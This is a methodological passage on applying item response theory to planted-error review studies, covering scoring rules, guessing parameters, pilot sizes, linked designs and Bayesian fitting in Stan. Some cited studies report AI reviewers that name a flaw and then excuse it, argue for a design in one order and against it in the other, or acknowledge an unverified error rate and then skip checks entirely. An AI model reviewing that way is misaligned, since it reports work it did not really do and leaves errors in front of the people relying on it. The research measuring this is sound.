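Suppose that 60% of raters with an ability of 0 flag a certain program, 45% point to the right place and 30% give the right explanation. In a Rasch model, the difficulty of the planted error is −0.4 if any flag counts, 0.2 if the place must be right and 0.8 if the explanation must be right. Changing only the scoring rule therefore moves the difficulty by more than a logit, so difficulties from two studies of the same errors are comparable only if both studies use the same rule.

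Shah and colleagues recorded the reason for every flag, so their results show when it matters whether any flag counts as a catch (the loose rule) or only one that gives the right reason (the strict rule). When the judges could read both the old and the new standard, the three strongest had almost the same number of catches under either rule. In an earlier pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, and it flagged all 24 wrong answers but named the replacement in only 11. For this model, these errors are too easy for their difficulty to be estimated under the loose rule and moderately difficult under the strict one.

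In a more awkward case from their main experiment, they gave the judges an official-looking record of which standards were still in force, with half of the replacements removed. Gemini caught one of the 24 errors whose replacement was missing. When they added an option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 and never named the replacement. Those 14 are misses under the strict rule, though a reader might well count them as useful warnings.

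The rule for which complaints count has to be the same for false alarms as for catches. GPT-5.5 complained about 10 of the 48 control answers, which cited the newer standard, but only one complaint concerned whether the standard was in force. Shah and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question prompted the others. The model caught 46 of the 48 wrong answers under either rule. Its θ − *b* is about 7.0 if the researcher ignores unrelated complaints and 4.5 if every complaint counts. Both figures are rough because they rest on very few misses and false alarms.

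A rater can still comment on every line even if a comment must point to the right place to count. A study with free-form reviews can limit the number of comments, or have someone check the ones that don't match a planted error, so that long reviews don't have an advantage.

### Guesses and lapses

In free reviews, hardly anyone hits on the right place and the right explanation by luck. Luck matters much more if the rater picks from a few options. The three-parameter logistic model, or 3PL, allows for this with a lower limit *c* on the chance of success. In the form given by *Face identification proficiency test designed using item response theory*, and with the logistic curve written out, it is

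P(catch) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The curve levels off at *c* for very weak raters instead of falling to zero. If *c* is 0.5, as in a choice between two options, a rater whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 75% of the time.

The four-parameter model (4PL) accounts for careless misses by strong raters. It lowers the upper limit on the probability of catching an error from 1 to a value such as 0.97.

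These limits change how far one surprising result moves the estimate of a rater's ability. The slope of the log-likelihood measures this effect. Suppose a rater catches an error that has a discrimination of 1 and lies three logits above their ability. The slope is 0.95 in the 2PL but only 0.15 with a lower limit of 0.2, because a lucky guess is now a more likely explanation. If the rater misses an error with the same discrimination that lies five logits below their ability, the slope is −0.99 in the 2PL but only −0.18 with an upper limit of 0.97, so skipping a page once lowers the estimate much less.

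Both limits are properties of the error, while flagging everything and skipping pages are mostly habits of the rater. A 3PL fit gives a rater who flags at random the same *c* as everyone else, so it doesn't replace clean controls. The limits are also hard to estimate, because only raters far below an error's difficulty give information about *c*, and only raters far above it give information about the upper limit.

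The 3PL formula fits a threshold model, in which a rater either notices the error or guesses. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* contrasts such models with signal detection theory, in which evidence comes in degrees. The same catch rate has a different interpretation under each. Under the threshold model, if *EduPanel*'s experts guess "wrong" 10% of the time when they notice nothing, their 44% catch rate means they noticed about 38% of the planted errors, since 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.44.

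If the experts become readier to object and flag 30% of the correct scores, the threshold account predicts a catch rate of 56%, because the extra flags are guesses. Signal detection theory predicts 73%, because the experts would act on weaker evidence that they already had. *EduPanel*'s rating scale allows a rough test. The threshold account implies an AUC of 0.69, and signal detection theory implies 0.79. The reported AUC is 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.80, which clearly favours signal detection theory, at least for data pooled over all experts.

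### Choosing between two versions

Another way to deal with raters who flag everything is to show them a sound document next to a flawed one and make them choose. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, did this with 1,858 pairs of proposed machine-learning experiments. Each pair contained a proposal from a published paper and a copy with a single planted flaw, usually made by changing about 2% of the text. A model had to pick the sounder design, and saw every pair twice, once in each order.

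Random guessing gives 50% correct in a single order and 25% correct in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% in a single order and 43% in both. When a model was right in only one order, that order often had the sound design first.

The two-line model from the start of this section also describes this behaviour if τ now stands for a preference for whichever design comes first. The log-odds of the right choice are θ − *b* + τ if the sound design is first and θ − *b* − τ if it is second. Suppose θ − *b* is 1. A rater with no preference picks correctly 73% of the time in each order and gets both orders right 53% of the time. If τ is also 1, the rater is right 88% of the time when the sound design comes first and 50% when it comes second. That averages 69%, and the rater gets both orders right only 44% of the time.

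The 25% chance level therefore holds only for a rater with no preference for either position. A rater who can't tell the designs apart (θ equal to *b*) but has a τ of 2 will be right in both orders about 10% of the time, and a rater who always picks the first design will never be right in both. A 3PL with *c* fixed at 0.25 would be wrong for both raters.

Ebadian and colleagues checked whether models' correct choices were lucky guesses. They took the 8,781 cases in which one of 19 models was right in exactly one order, and had another model compare its reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. An exact match had to name the same part of the design, the same change and the same reason the change was harmful. The reasoning matched exactly in 85.5% of cases. In 14.4% it named the right part but gave a different reason, and in eight cases the model found nothing.

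They conclude that these successes are usually based on the real flaw. But the share that named the right part is weak evidence for this, because a model that sees both versions side by side can look for the difference. The share that gave the right reason is better evidence, but the same models chose the flawed design when the order changed. Ebadian and colleagues found that models sometimes name a flaw and then excuse it as standard practice, or argue for it in one order and against it in the other.

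The stricter rule also penalizes weaker models more. The reasoning fell short of an exact match in 7% of the cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and in 26% for MiniMax M2.5. If that pattern holds for other errors, requiring the right explanation makes an error more discriminating as well as harder.

Choosing between two versions of a proposal is easier than judging one on its own. Models picked the sound proposal from a pair 4 to 19 percentage points more often than they gave it the higher score when rating each proposal separately from 0 to 100. The two methods agreed only weakly on which pairs were hard, with rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.26. So a difficulty estimated from pairs is a poor guide to how hard the same flaw would be for a reviewer who sees only the flawed document.

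The analysis also needs a rule for refusals. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer on 7.8% of the pairs. It was right in both orders on 79.6% of the pairs it answered, or 73.5% of all pairs if refusals count as errors. Counting refusals as errors makes the flaws in the refused pairs look harder, although the model never judged them.

*Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (Bradley and Massof, 2019) argues that signal detection theory suits forced choices better than item response theory does. It assumes that each option produces an internal response and the person picks the option with the strongest one. Someone who can only guess has a sensitivity (d′) of 0, however many options there are. In the Rasch model, the same person's ability equals the error's difficulty if there are two options, but is 0.7 logits below it if there are three.

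In one study, 50 people with impaired sight did three tasks with photographs of faces, one with two options and two with three. For a given number of options, the difficulties from the Rasch model plotted against those from signal detection theory lay close to a straight line, but the lines for two and three options were offset from each other. The researchers conclude that the Rasch model is a good approximation as long as the number of options is small and the same for every question.

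Bradley and Massof also object to the parameter *c* because people can do worse than chance, for example if they have learned the material wrongly. That seems a real possibility for planted errors. Ebadian and colleagues found that models prefer flawed designs that look more specific or more conventional, and such flaws can lead a rater to do worse than chance.

### Joining sensitivity, specificity and difficulty

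Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, bring most of these parameters together in one model. They designed it for data in which nobody knows the right answers, such as X-rays that several dentists have marked as showing early tooth decay or not. Each rater has two abilities: sensitivity, for the items where the condition is present, and specificity, for the rest. The chance that a rater is correct is

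λ + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−δ(α − β)))

where α is the rater's sensitivity or specificity, depending on the item, and β, δ and λ are the item's difficulty, discrimination and guessability. Apart from the choice between two abilities, this is the 3PL. The model also has to estimate which items are positive, a step that a planted-error study can skip because the researcher knows where the errors are.

If we set δ to 1 and λ to 0, the model is almost the same as the one with τ. A rater's τ is the specificity with the sign reversed, and θ is the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The difference is that clean documents now have a difficulty too, so those that look suspicious draw more false alarms. Han and colleagues call a rater spammy if the ratings don't depend on the item, for example if sensitivity is 40% and specificity is 60%. Such a rater has a θ of zero. They restrict θ to positive values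 because otherwise the model would fit the data equally well with every label reversed and most raters reliably wrong.

They fitted 18 versions of the model to two sets of data. In the first, five dentists each rated about 4,000 X-rays. In the second, nearly 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each judged some of about 3,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence implied the other. To test a version, they simulated new data from the fitted model and compared the number of positive votes per rater and per item with the real numbers. A *p*-value close to zero means that the model can't reproduce the data.

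| Version of the model | X-rays, per rater | X-rays, per item | Sentences, per rater | Sentences, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity only | 0.462 | under 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| With difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| With difficulty and discrimination | 0.046 | 0.289 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| With difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.120 | 0.010 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

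The first row is the Dawid–Skene model, which researchers have used for such data since 1979. It treats all items as equally hard and predicted too many X-rays with split votes. Han and colleagues count the other three versions as passing on the X-rays, although only the version with difficulty alone passes both tests comfortably. On the sentences, no version reproduced the votes per item, so their conclusion that the models with item effects pass both tests holds only for the X-rays.

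Their other test, which measures how well a model predicts a rating left out of the data, gave a different result. For the X-rays, the best predictions came from a version with difficulty and discrimination but a single accuracy for each rater. For the sentences, they came from a version with item difficulty and no differences between raters. Neither version reproduced the votes per item. Han and colleagues note that the Mechanical Turk workers each did far fewer ratings than the dentists, and that more of them were spammy. There may be too few ratings from each worker for individual parameters to improve the predictions.

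## How should the pilot be run, and how many raters does it need?

In the pilot, raters review documents with planted errors to estimate how hard each error is before the main study. The precision of those estimates depends mainly on how many raters attempt each error. The pilot also has to link the errors through shared raters. It should resemble the main study, because a change in working conditions can make the same error much easier or harder.

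### Full and linked designs

In a full design, every rater reviews every error. At the pace of OpenAI's contractors, about fifty minutes per piece of code, thirty errors would take one person 25 hours. A linked design divides the errors into blocks and gives each rater only some of the blocks, so that the raters' assignments overlap. Suppose there are three blocks of ten errors, X, Y and Z. One group of raters gets X and Y, another gets Y and Z, and a third gets Z and X.

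| Design | Raters | Errors per rater | Hours per rater | Raters per error | Standard error of a rater's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0.37 |
| Linked, two blocks each | 45 | 20 | 17 | 30 | 0.45 |
| No overlap, one block each | 90 | 10 | 8 | 30 | 0.63 |

All three designs take 900 reviews. The last column assumes that the rater catches half of the errors.

The design with no overlap gives each rater the least work, but it can't put errors from different blocks on one scale, just as the first table couldn't rank raters A and B without C and D. If the raters with each block catch half of its errors, all abilities and difficulties could be 0, or those for block Y could all be 1 and the rest 0. Both possibilities give the same catch rates, so more data from the same design couldn't distinguish them. According to Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes*, a help page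 for Linacre's program Facets, infinitely many sets of estimates fit such data equally well.

Comparisons within a block remain valid, but the analyst may not notice that comparisons between blocks have failed, because the standard errors and fit statistics don't change, according to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*. Many programs for the 2PL still return a single set of estimates because they assume that all raters come from one population with an average ability of zero. Random assignment to blocks makes that assumption reasonable. But if abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the average abilities of two groups of 30 raters will still typically differ by about a quarter of a logit, which shifts all the difficulties in a block together.

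In the linked design, some raters have seen both X and Y, so we can use their catches and misses to compare the difficulty of the two blocks. The overlap must contain both catches and misses, because we can't tell which group of raters is stronger from a shared error that everyone catches.

Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, simulated pairs of tests with 20 to 80 items each, of which 5 to 25% were shared. Estimates of ability and discrimination improved with the share of common items and with test length, with diminishing returns, and a longer test partly made up for a smaller share. Shared items with high discrimination worked better than others. One earlier study they review found that five shared items were too few alongside 45 others, while ten were enough. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences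 of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, studied essay marking, where the link consists of work that all the markers have scored. A smaller link affected the estimates for markers more than those for students or tasks, although all of them remained fairly stable.

Very few ratings are needed to link the raters. Linacre, in *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, describes a plan for marking essays that needs only 96 ratings, 8% of the number in the full plan, but gives low precision. Links that rely on so few ratings are also easy to break. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that raters who are supposed to change partners may not do so, which splits the data into separate subsets. It advises starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings come in, while there is still time to repair the plan.

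### Clean and flawed versions of one document

The best control for a planted error is the same document without the error, but no rater should see both versions. A rater who has read the sound version can find the error by remembering the original text, without any skill at reviewing. Weber and colleagues describe the general problem in repeated testing, where people may need less effort the second time for items they couldn't solve the first time, so their scores rise although their ability hasn't. For the same reason, no rater should see two copies of a document with different planted errors. A model can review every version if each review takes place in a separate session with no record of the others.

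Tossing a coin for each rater and each document to decide whether the rater reads the flawed or the clean version is better than splitting the raters into two fixed groups. If one half read the flawed versions of the odd-numbered documents and the clean versions of the even-numbered ones, and the other half did the reverse, the two halves would never attempt the same error, which would recreate the design with no overlap. With coin tosses for 60 raters and 30 documents, about 30 raters will attempt each error, another 30 will read its clean version, and about 15 will attempt both of any two errors.

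### How precise is a difficulty?

An attempt at an error gives the most information about its difficulty when the outcome is hardest to predict. In the Rasch model, the amount is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a catch. It is 0.25 at a catch rate of 50% and 0.09 at 10%. If *N* raters with about the same chance of a catch attempt the error, the standard error of its difficulty is approximately

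1 / √(*N* × *p*(1 − *p*))

| Raters per error | 50% catch rate | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The true difficulty lies within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time. If 30 raters look for an error and half catch it, this margin is 0.7 logits either way. If only 10% catch it, the margin is 1.2 logits, three-quarters of the distance between the typical crowd rater and the typical expert in the running example. Halving the margin takes four times as many raters. When raters differ in skill, using the overall catch rate in the formula gives a margin that is slightly too small, because raters provide the most information when their own chance of catching the error is near 50%.

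Linacre (1994), in *Sample Size and Item Calibration [or Person Measure] Stability*, turned the formula into widely cited rules. To estimate a difficulty to within one logit of its stable value, he recommends 30 people for 95% confidence and 50 for 99%. To estimate it to within half a logit, he recommends 100 and 150. Wright and Tennant, in *Sample Size Again*, give 200 instead of 150, but they agree that 30 people are enough for a pilot. Linacre would add 10 to 40% if people take the test under different conditions or have had different training, as is the case in most groups of reviewers.

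Linacre's rules assume catch rates between about 13% and 87%. By the formula, an error with a 10% catch rate needs about 44 raters for a margin of one logit, and one with a 5% catch rate needs 84. Linacre also gives a rule of thumb that works without knowing the catch rate in advance, at least eight catches and eight misses per error. With exactly eight of each, the standard error is 0.5, so the margin is one logit. An error that 10% of raters catch will take about 80 raters to reach eight catches. The formula gives too few raters for such errors because it relies on an approximation that works poorly for a handful of catches. If 30 raters attempt an error with a 5% catch rate, there is a 21% chance that none of them catches it, which leaves its difficulty with no finite estimate.

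A pilot with 30 raters can be good enough for a study that compares raters on many errors, but a study that picks particular errors for their difficulty needs more. In *Item Recalibration and Stability*, Lunz and Bergstrom (1995) re-estimated the difficulties of exam questions from samples of 30, 50 and 100 candidates. The difficulties were quite unstable, but no candidate's estimated ability moved by more than its standard error of 0.3 logits. Mistakes in the difficulties largely average out over a long exam.

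For a linked design or an unusual mix of errors, the researcher can simulate the pilot before running it. Schroeders and Gnambs (2024), in *Example 1*, provide code for two test forms of 18 items that share six. The code simulates responses, deletes those the design would leave missing, fits a Rasch model and compares the estimated difficulties with the true ones. It does this 438 times for each sample size from 100 to 600. irtsim's *Paper Example 1* reproduces the exercise with a newer program. With 100 people, the root mean squared error was 0.50 logits for an item with a difficulty of −2 and 0.37 for one near −1. Schroeders and Gnambs aimed for 0.22 (a mean squared error of 0.05). Only about 50 of the 100 people took each form, so each unshared item had only about 50 responses.

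### Why discrimination needs more raters

Raters with about an even chance of catching an error give a direct measure of its difficulty. Estimating its discrimination requires comparing weaker raters with stronger ones, and raters whose ability equals the error's difficulty add nothing to that estimate.

Suppose 15 typical crowd raters and 15 typical experts attempt error B from the running example (difficulty 0.2, discrimination 1.8). Their catch rates of 14% and 75% differ by 2.9 in log-odds, and dividing by the 1.6 logits between their abilities gives the discrimination. But the difference between the two catch rates is more uncertain than either rate alone. Even if the researcher knew every rater's ability exactly, the 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 3.0 for the discrimination and from about −0.3 to 0.7 for the difficulty. Thirty raters therefore couldn't distinguish error B's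 discrimination from error A's, which is 1. With 100 raters, the interval for the discrimination would still run from about 1.2 to 2.4.

In a real pilot, the raters' abilities are also estimates, and the raters may all come from one pool, so their abilities may vary less. If abilities vary half as much, measuring the slope equally well takes almost three times as many raters. This is a reason to include both experts and crowd raters in the pilot, even if the main study will use only one group.

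The usual recommendation for the 2PL is 500 people. König, Spoden and Frey (2020), in *An Optimized Bayesian Hierarchical Two-Parameter Logistic Model for Small-Sample Item Calibration*, tested whether a hierarchical Bayesian model works with fewer. The model estimates the average and spread of the discriminations across the whole test and pulls each one towards the average, more strongly if they all appear similar. Data from the other items therefore help estimate the discrimination of an item with little data of its own.

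One study simulated 50 to 500 people answering 25 or 50 items, with 100 data sets for each combination. The hierarchical model's estimates became only slightly worse as the sample shrank from 500 people to 100, but deteriorated below that. A Bayesian model without pooling underestimated discriminations in almost every condition. Two popular least-squares methods did worse, with up to 43% of their runs giving unusable results. They gave no usable results with 50 items and 75 or fewer people.

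This is encouraging, but the simulation was favourable to the method. The data were generated from a 2PL model, and almost all discriminations lay between about 0.5 and 2.2. Abilities followed a normal distribution, whereas a pilot that mixes crowd raters with experts may have two clusters of ability with few raters in between. König and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one set of values for the spread. In the linked design with three blocks, 100 attempts per error also requires 150 raters.

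Weber and colleagues found a similar limit for linked tests. Samples of fewer than 100 people gave inadequate results, while a sample of 100 was defensible under some conditions, with a slight risk that the fitting procedure would not settle on an answer. *HBMIRT*, which introduces software for such models, reports that the Bayesian advantage in small samples depends on a good choice of prior. The prior is the distribution of plausible values that the analyst specifies before seeing the data.

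Priors can come from the text of the items. *Using item parameter predictions for reducing calibration sample requirements* (2026) predicts how hard exam questions are from their wording. Such predictions are usually too inaccurate to replace a pilot, but they can serve as priors for a small one. A researcher with 30 to 100 raters per error and no such information should probably fit the Rasch model rather than try to estimate the slopes.

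Repeated runs of one model don't count as additional raters. A hundred runs give that model's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, but they all have the same ability level, so they can't show how the catch rate rises with skill. Kang's simulations recovered the ranking of systems with only 8 to 12 of them, but each system made 200 to 1,000 attempts at each item it was given. Ranking systems is also easier than estimating a slope.

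### A pretest with three people

Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, shows how little a very small pretest can establish. In this experiment, teams of five AI agents reviewed a specification with three planted errors for a fictional employee wellness app. One paragraph required the app to process data in real time and also to hold it for a daily batch. A supposedly secure piece of code put user input straight into a database query, a vulnerability known as SQL injection. The app also tracked employees' behaviour by default, with the opt-out three menus deep.

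To check the difficulty of the errors, Fukui asked one programmer and two clinical psychologists to identify any problems in the specification, without telling them that it contained planted errors. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the catch rates are not in the paper but follow from the counts:

| Planted error | Caught by | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1 of 3 (programmer, partly) | 1% to 91% |
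| SQL injection | 1 of 3 (programmer) | 1% to 91% |
| Hidden opt-out | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |

An interval of 1% to 91% for the catch rate spans about seven logits, from an error that is nearly impossible to catch to one that is easy. The intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the pretest whether the opt-out is easier than the other two errors. If the true catch rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as 1 of 3 against 3 of 3 would occur 40% of the time.

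The intervals also assume that the three people are a random sample from one population. Only the programmer saw the SQL injection, which suggests that its difficulty depends on whether the rater can read code. The figure of one in three combines the rate at which programmers catch the error with the rate at which psychologists do, and the pretest had only one programmer for estimating the first rate.

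The counts also depend on the scoring rule. The programmer noticed a related problem in the data pipeline but not the contradiction itself, so under a strict rule, none of the three people found it. All three commented on the privacy section, but only one described the whole tracking scheme, including its buried opt-out.

Fukui treated the results as a rough gradient, with one error that anyone could notice and two that took technical expertise. This difference hardly mattered for the models. In a pilot of five runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents caught the contradiction and the opt-out every time and the SQL injection four times. In the main experiment, the teams caught at least one error in every run under all conditions. Fukui concludes that hiding a coordinator from the agents distorted their internal states in a way that evaluating their output could not reveal. But scores were at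 the ceiling, so this measure also couldn't have shown a moderate decline in reviewing. By contrast, an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, never caught the contradiction in 26 pilot runs.

Small pretests are still useful for finding unclear instructions and errors that are far too easy or hard. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) ran four rounds with 15 people in total before an experiment on code review, and improved the design after each. They planted two kinds of bug that are common in Java programs. The 106 developers in the main experiment caught 49% of one kind and 47% of the other, which is close to ideal.

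### Position in the document

That experiment tested whether an error's position affects its chance of being found. The developers reviewed a change to five files, with one planted bug in the first file and another in the last. One bug was a discount rule that left out customers at level 2, and the other was a missing "break" statement that made the program overwrite the shipping cost for the UK. Fregnan and colleagues randomly assigned each developer to one of two file orders, which differed only in that the two files with bugs were swapped.

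| Bug | Caught when first | Caught when last | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 1.01 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.37 |

The odds of catching the discount bug were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, which makes the bug about one logit harder in the Rasch model. The effect for the missing break was in the same direction but not statistically significant. These results don't show that position matters for one bug and not the other, because the two effects differ by 0.64 logits, with a standard error nearly as large.

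Developers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most of them didn't think a file's position had influenced them, so asking them afterwards would not have revealed the problem.

An error's position in the document is therefore part of the item. A researcher can keep each error in the same place in the pilot and the main study, or vary its place at random so that the difficulty is an average over positions. The order of documents within a session needs the same treatment, because if block Z always comes last, any effect of tiredness will look like extra difficulty in that block. Errors in the same document can also affect one another's chances of being found.

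### Time limits and the expected number of errors

A time limit can matter as much as position. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding a flaw within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is 20 minutes, a rater has a 39% chance of finding the flaw in 10 minutes, 63% in 20 and 86% in 40. Each of these doublings makes the error easier by about one logit or slightly more.

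Lijo tested the effect of a limit on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs about three companies' quarterly results. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. It caught 32% of planted wrong figures with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The test limited effort rather than time and covered only one model, but it shows how much a limit alone can change a catch rate. The developers in the code review experiment set their own pace, and those who took longer were no more likely to find either bug. A time limit could still lower the catch rate, because people who take longer may be slower or less familiar with the code.

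Raters may also behave differently if they know that errors were planted. Fregnan and colleagues didn't tell the developers, and Fukui didn't tell the three evaluators. Neither study compared informed raters with uninformed ones, so we can't estimate the effect from them. Informed raters might search longer or just report more doubtful cases, and clean controls help distinguish the two.

There is better evidence on the effect of raters' beliefs about how common errors are, although again only for one AI reviewer. In another part of the experiment, Lijo gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 40 briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, with different stated error rates. When he told it the true rate of 30%, it corrected all 12. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, out of a possible nine, and checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs. It corrected only 3 of the 12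 wrong figures, so 22.5% of the briefs still contained one.

The whole loss came from the reviewer not looking up lines that would have exposed wrong figures. Whenever it looked up such a line, it corrected the figure. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. It often repeated that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

Part of the effect came from the instructions, which counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an uncaught error as 10 hours. With those values, checking all nine lines is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong. The reviewer mostly checked every line when the share of wrong briefs was above 4.5% and none when it was below. Without such values, a reviewer might change its effort more gradually. Lijo notes that the experiment gives no direct evidence about people, but he also cites research on visual search, where people miss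 more targets when targets are rare.

The pilot and the main study should therefore have a similar share of flawed documents, and the researcher should tell the raters similar things about that share in both. A low share can require many more raters. If each rater reads 30 documents and the researcher wants 30 attempts at each of 30 errors, 60 raters are enough when half of the documents are flawed, but 300 are needed when one in ten is. To use fewer raters, the researcher can run the pilot with half of the documents flawed and then retest a few of the errors at the lower share, with new raters from the same pool. If those errors all become harder by about the same amount, the researcher can add that amount to the difficulties of the other errors.

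## How are difficulty and discrimination fitted, and how is a bad item found?

A pilot ends with a table of catches and misses. Fitting a model means searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make this table most probable. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if rater *j* caught error *i* and 0 if they missed it, and let *p*ᵢⱼ be the chance of a catch under the model. If catches are independent once ability is known, the probability of the whole table, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its cells. Programs work with its logarithm:

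ln L = Σ [*x*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *x*ᵢⱼ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)]

A catch adds ln *p* to the log-likelihood and a miss adds ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the modelled probability of a catch. Empty cells add nothing, so a linked design needs no special treatment. The main methods differ in how they handle the raters' abilities, which are also unknown.

### Joint and conditional likelihood

Joint maximum likelihood estimates the raters' abilities and the errors' difficulties at the same time. In the Rasch model, the best estimates make the expected number of catches equal the actual number for every rater and every error. A program can find them by adjusting the abilities, then the difficulties, and repeating.

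Joint estimation has a flaw that is easiest to see with two errors. In the earlier example, 90 raters caught exactly one of two errors, and 66 of them caught the first, so the second was 1.01 logits harder. For each of these raters, it estimates an ability halfway between the two difficulties, because that is where the expected number of catches is one. At that ability, the chance of catching the first error has to be 66 in 90, which is 1.01 logits above even odds. Half the gap is then 1.01 logits, so the whole gap is 2.02, twice the right answer.

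Testing 9,000 raters instead of 90 wouldn't help, because each new rater adds an unknown ability and only two observations to estimate it from. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent. *A Note on Improving Variational Estimation for Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (2023) attributes this to the Neyman–Scott phenomenon, in which the number of unknowns grows with the sample. The distortion shrinks as more planted errors are added. With *n* errors, the estimated difficulties are too spread out by a factor of roughly *n*/(*n* − 1), or about 3% for thirty errors, and multiplying them by (*n* − 1)/*n* removes most of the distortion. If ten AI models review thousands of errors, the models' estimated abilities are too spread out instead, by about 11%.

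Conditional maximum likelihood avoids the problem because ability cancels out of the calculation. It takes each rater's number of catches as given and models which errors the rater caught. Under the Rasch model, the probability that a rater caught a particular set of errors, given the size of the set, is proportional to the product of exp(−*b*) over the errors in the set.

Suppose errors A, B and C from the running example kept their difficulties of −1.5, 0.2 and 2.0 but all had a discrimination of 1. The three factors would be 4.48, 0.82 and 0.14. Among raters who caught exactly one error, 82% would have caught A, 15% B and 2.5% C, whatever their ability. The fit chooses the difficulties that best match the observed shares. Raters who catch everything or nothing add no information, because there is only one way to do either. The method doesn't work for the 2PL with unknown discriminations,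 because the number of catches is no longer a sufficient statistic.

### Marginal likelihood and the EM algorithm

Marginal maximum likelihood works for both models. It treats the raters as a sample from a population and averages the probability of each rater's results over all the abilities the rater might have. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) fits a 2PL this way, using the common assumption that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This leaves only the difficulties and discriminations to estimate, and their number doesn't grow with the number of raters. According to *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the statistics, this method displaced joint estimation as the dominant one, and the joint and marginal likelihoods approach each other when there are many people and many items.

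The usual way to find the maximum is the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm:

1. Choose a grid of abilities, such as 41 points from −4 to 4, and weight each point in proportion to the height of the normal curve there. Give every error a starting discrimination of 1 and a starting difficulty of minus the log-odds of its catch rate. (For an error with no catches or no misses, add half a catch and half a miss first.)
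2. For each rater, calculate the probability of their catches and misses at every grid point, multiply it by the point's weight, and divide by the total so that the rater's shares add up to 1.
3. For each error and grid point, add up the shares of the raters who attempted the error, which gives *n*, and of those who caught it, which gives *r*.
4. For each error, find the *a* and *b* that maximise the sum of *r* ln *p* + (*n* − *r*) ln(1 − *p*) over the grid. This is a logistic regression of catches on ability.
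5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no parameter changes by more than 0.001.

For example, step 2 could use a grid with only two equally weighted points, −0.8 for crowd raters and +0.8 for experts. The chance of catching only error A is 52% for a rater at −0.8 and 17% for a rater at +0.8. A rater who catches only error A therefore counts as 0.76 of a rater at −0.8 and 0.24 of a rater at +0.8.

The algorithm does not return the raters' abilities. The common solution is to estimate them afterwards in a second fit (*Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference*, 2021). If the pilot mixes crowd raters with experts, it's better to give each group its own mean ability than to assume one normal distribution for both.

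### A Bayesian fit

A Bayesian fit combines the likelihood with a prior for every unknown and returns a range of plausible values for each, called the posterior. The program below is in Stan, a language for Bayesian models. It fits a 2PL with hierarchical priors, the kind of pooling that König and colleagues tested on small samples.

```stan
data {
  int<lower=1> I;                     // planted errors
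  int<lower=1> J;                     // raters
  int<lower=1> N;                     // attempts
  array[N] int<lower=1, upper=I> ii;  // error in attempt n
  array[N] int<lower=1, upper=J> jj;  // rater in attempt n
  array[N] int<lower=0, upper=1> y;   // 1 = catch, 0 = miss
}
parameters {
  vector[J] theta;
  vector[I] b;
  vector[I] log_a;
  real mu_b;
  real mu_a;
  real<lower=0> sigma_b;
  real<lower=0> sigma_a;
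}
model {
  theta ~ normal(0, 1);
  b ~ normal(mu_b, sigma_b);
  log_a ~ normal(mu_a, sigma_a);
  mu_b ~ normal(0, 2);
  sigma_b ~ normal(0, 1.5);
  mu_a ~ normal(0, 0.5);
  sigma_a ~ normal(0, 0.5);
  y ~ bernoulli_logit(exp(log_a[ii]) .* (theta[jj] - b[ii]));
}
```

The line for theta sets the zero and the unit of the scale. The smaller sigma_a is, the more strongly the fit pulls each discrimination towards the average. Stan's own hierarchical 2PL also lets log *a* and *b* be correlated across errors. With little data, the sampler may run better if the model describes each difficulty by its distance from the mean, which Stan's *Item-response theory models* calls a non-centered form.

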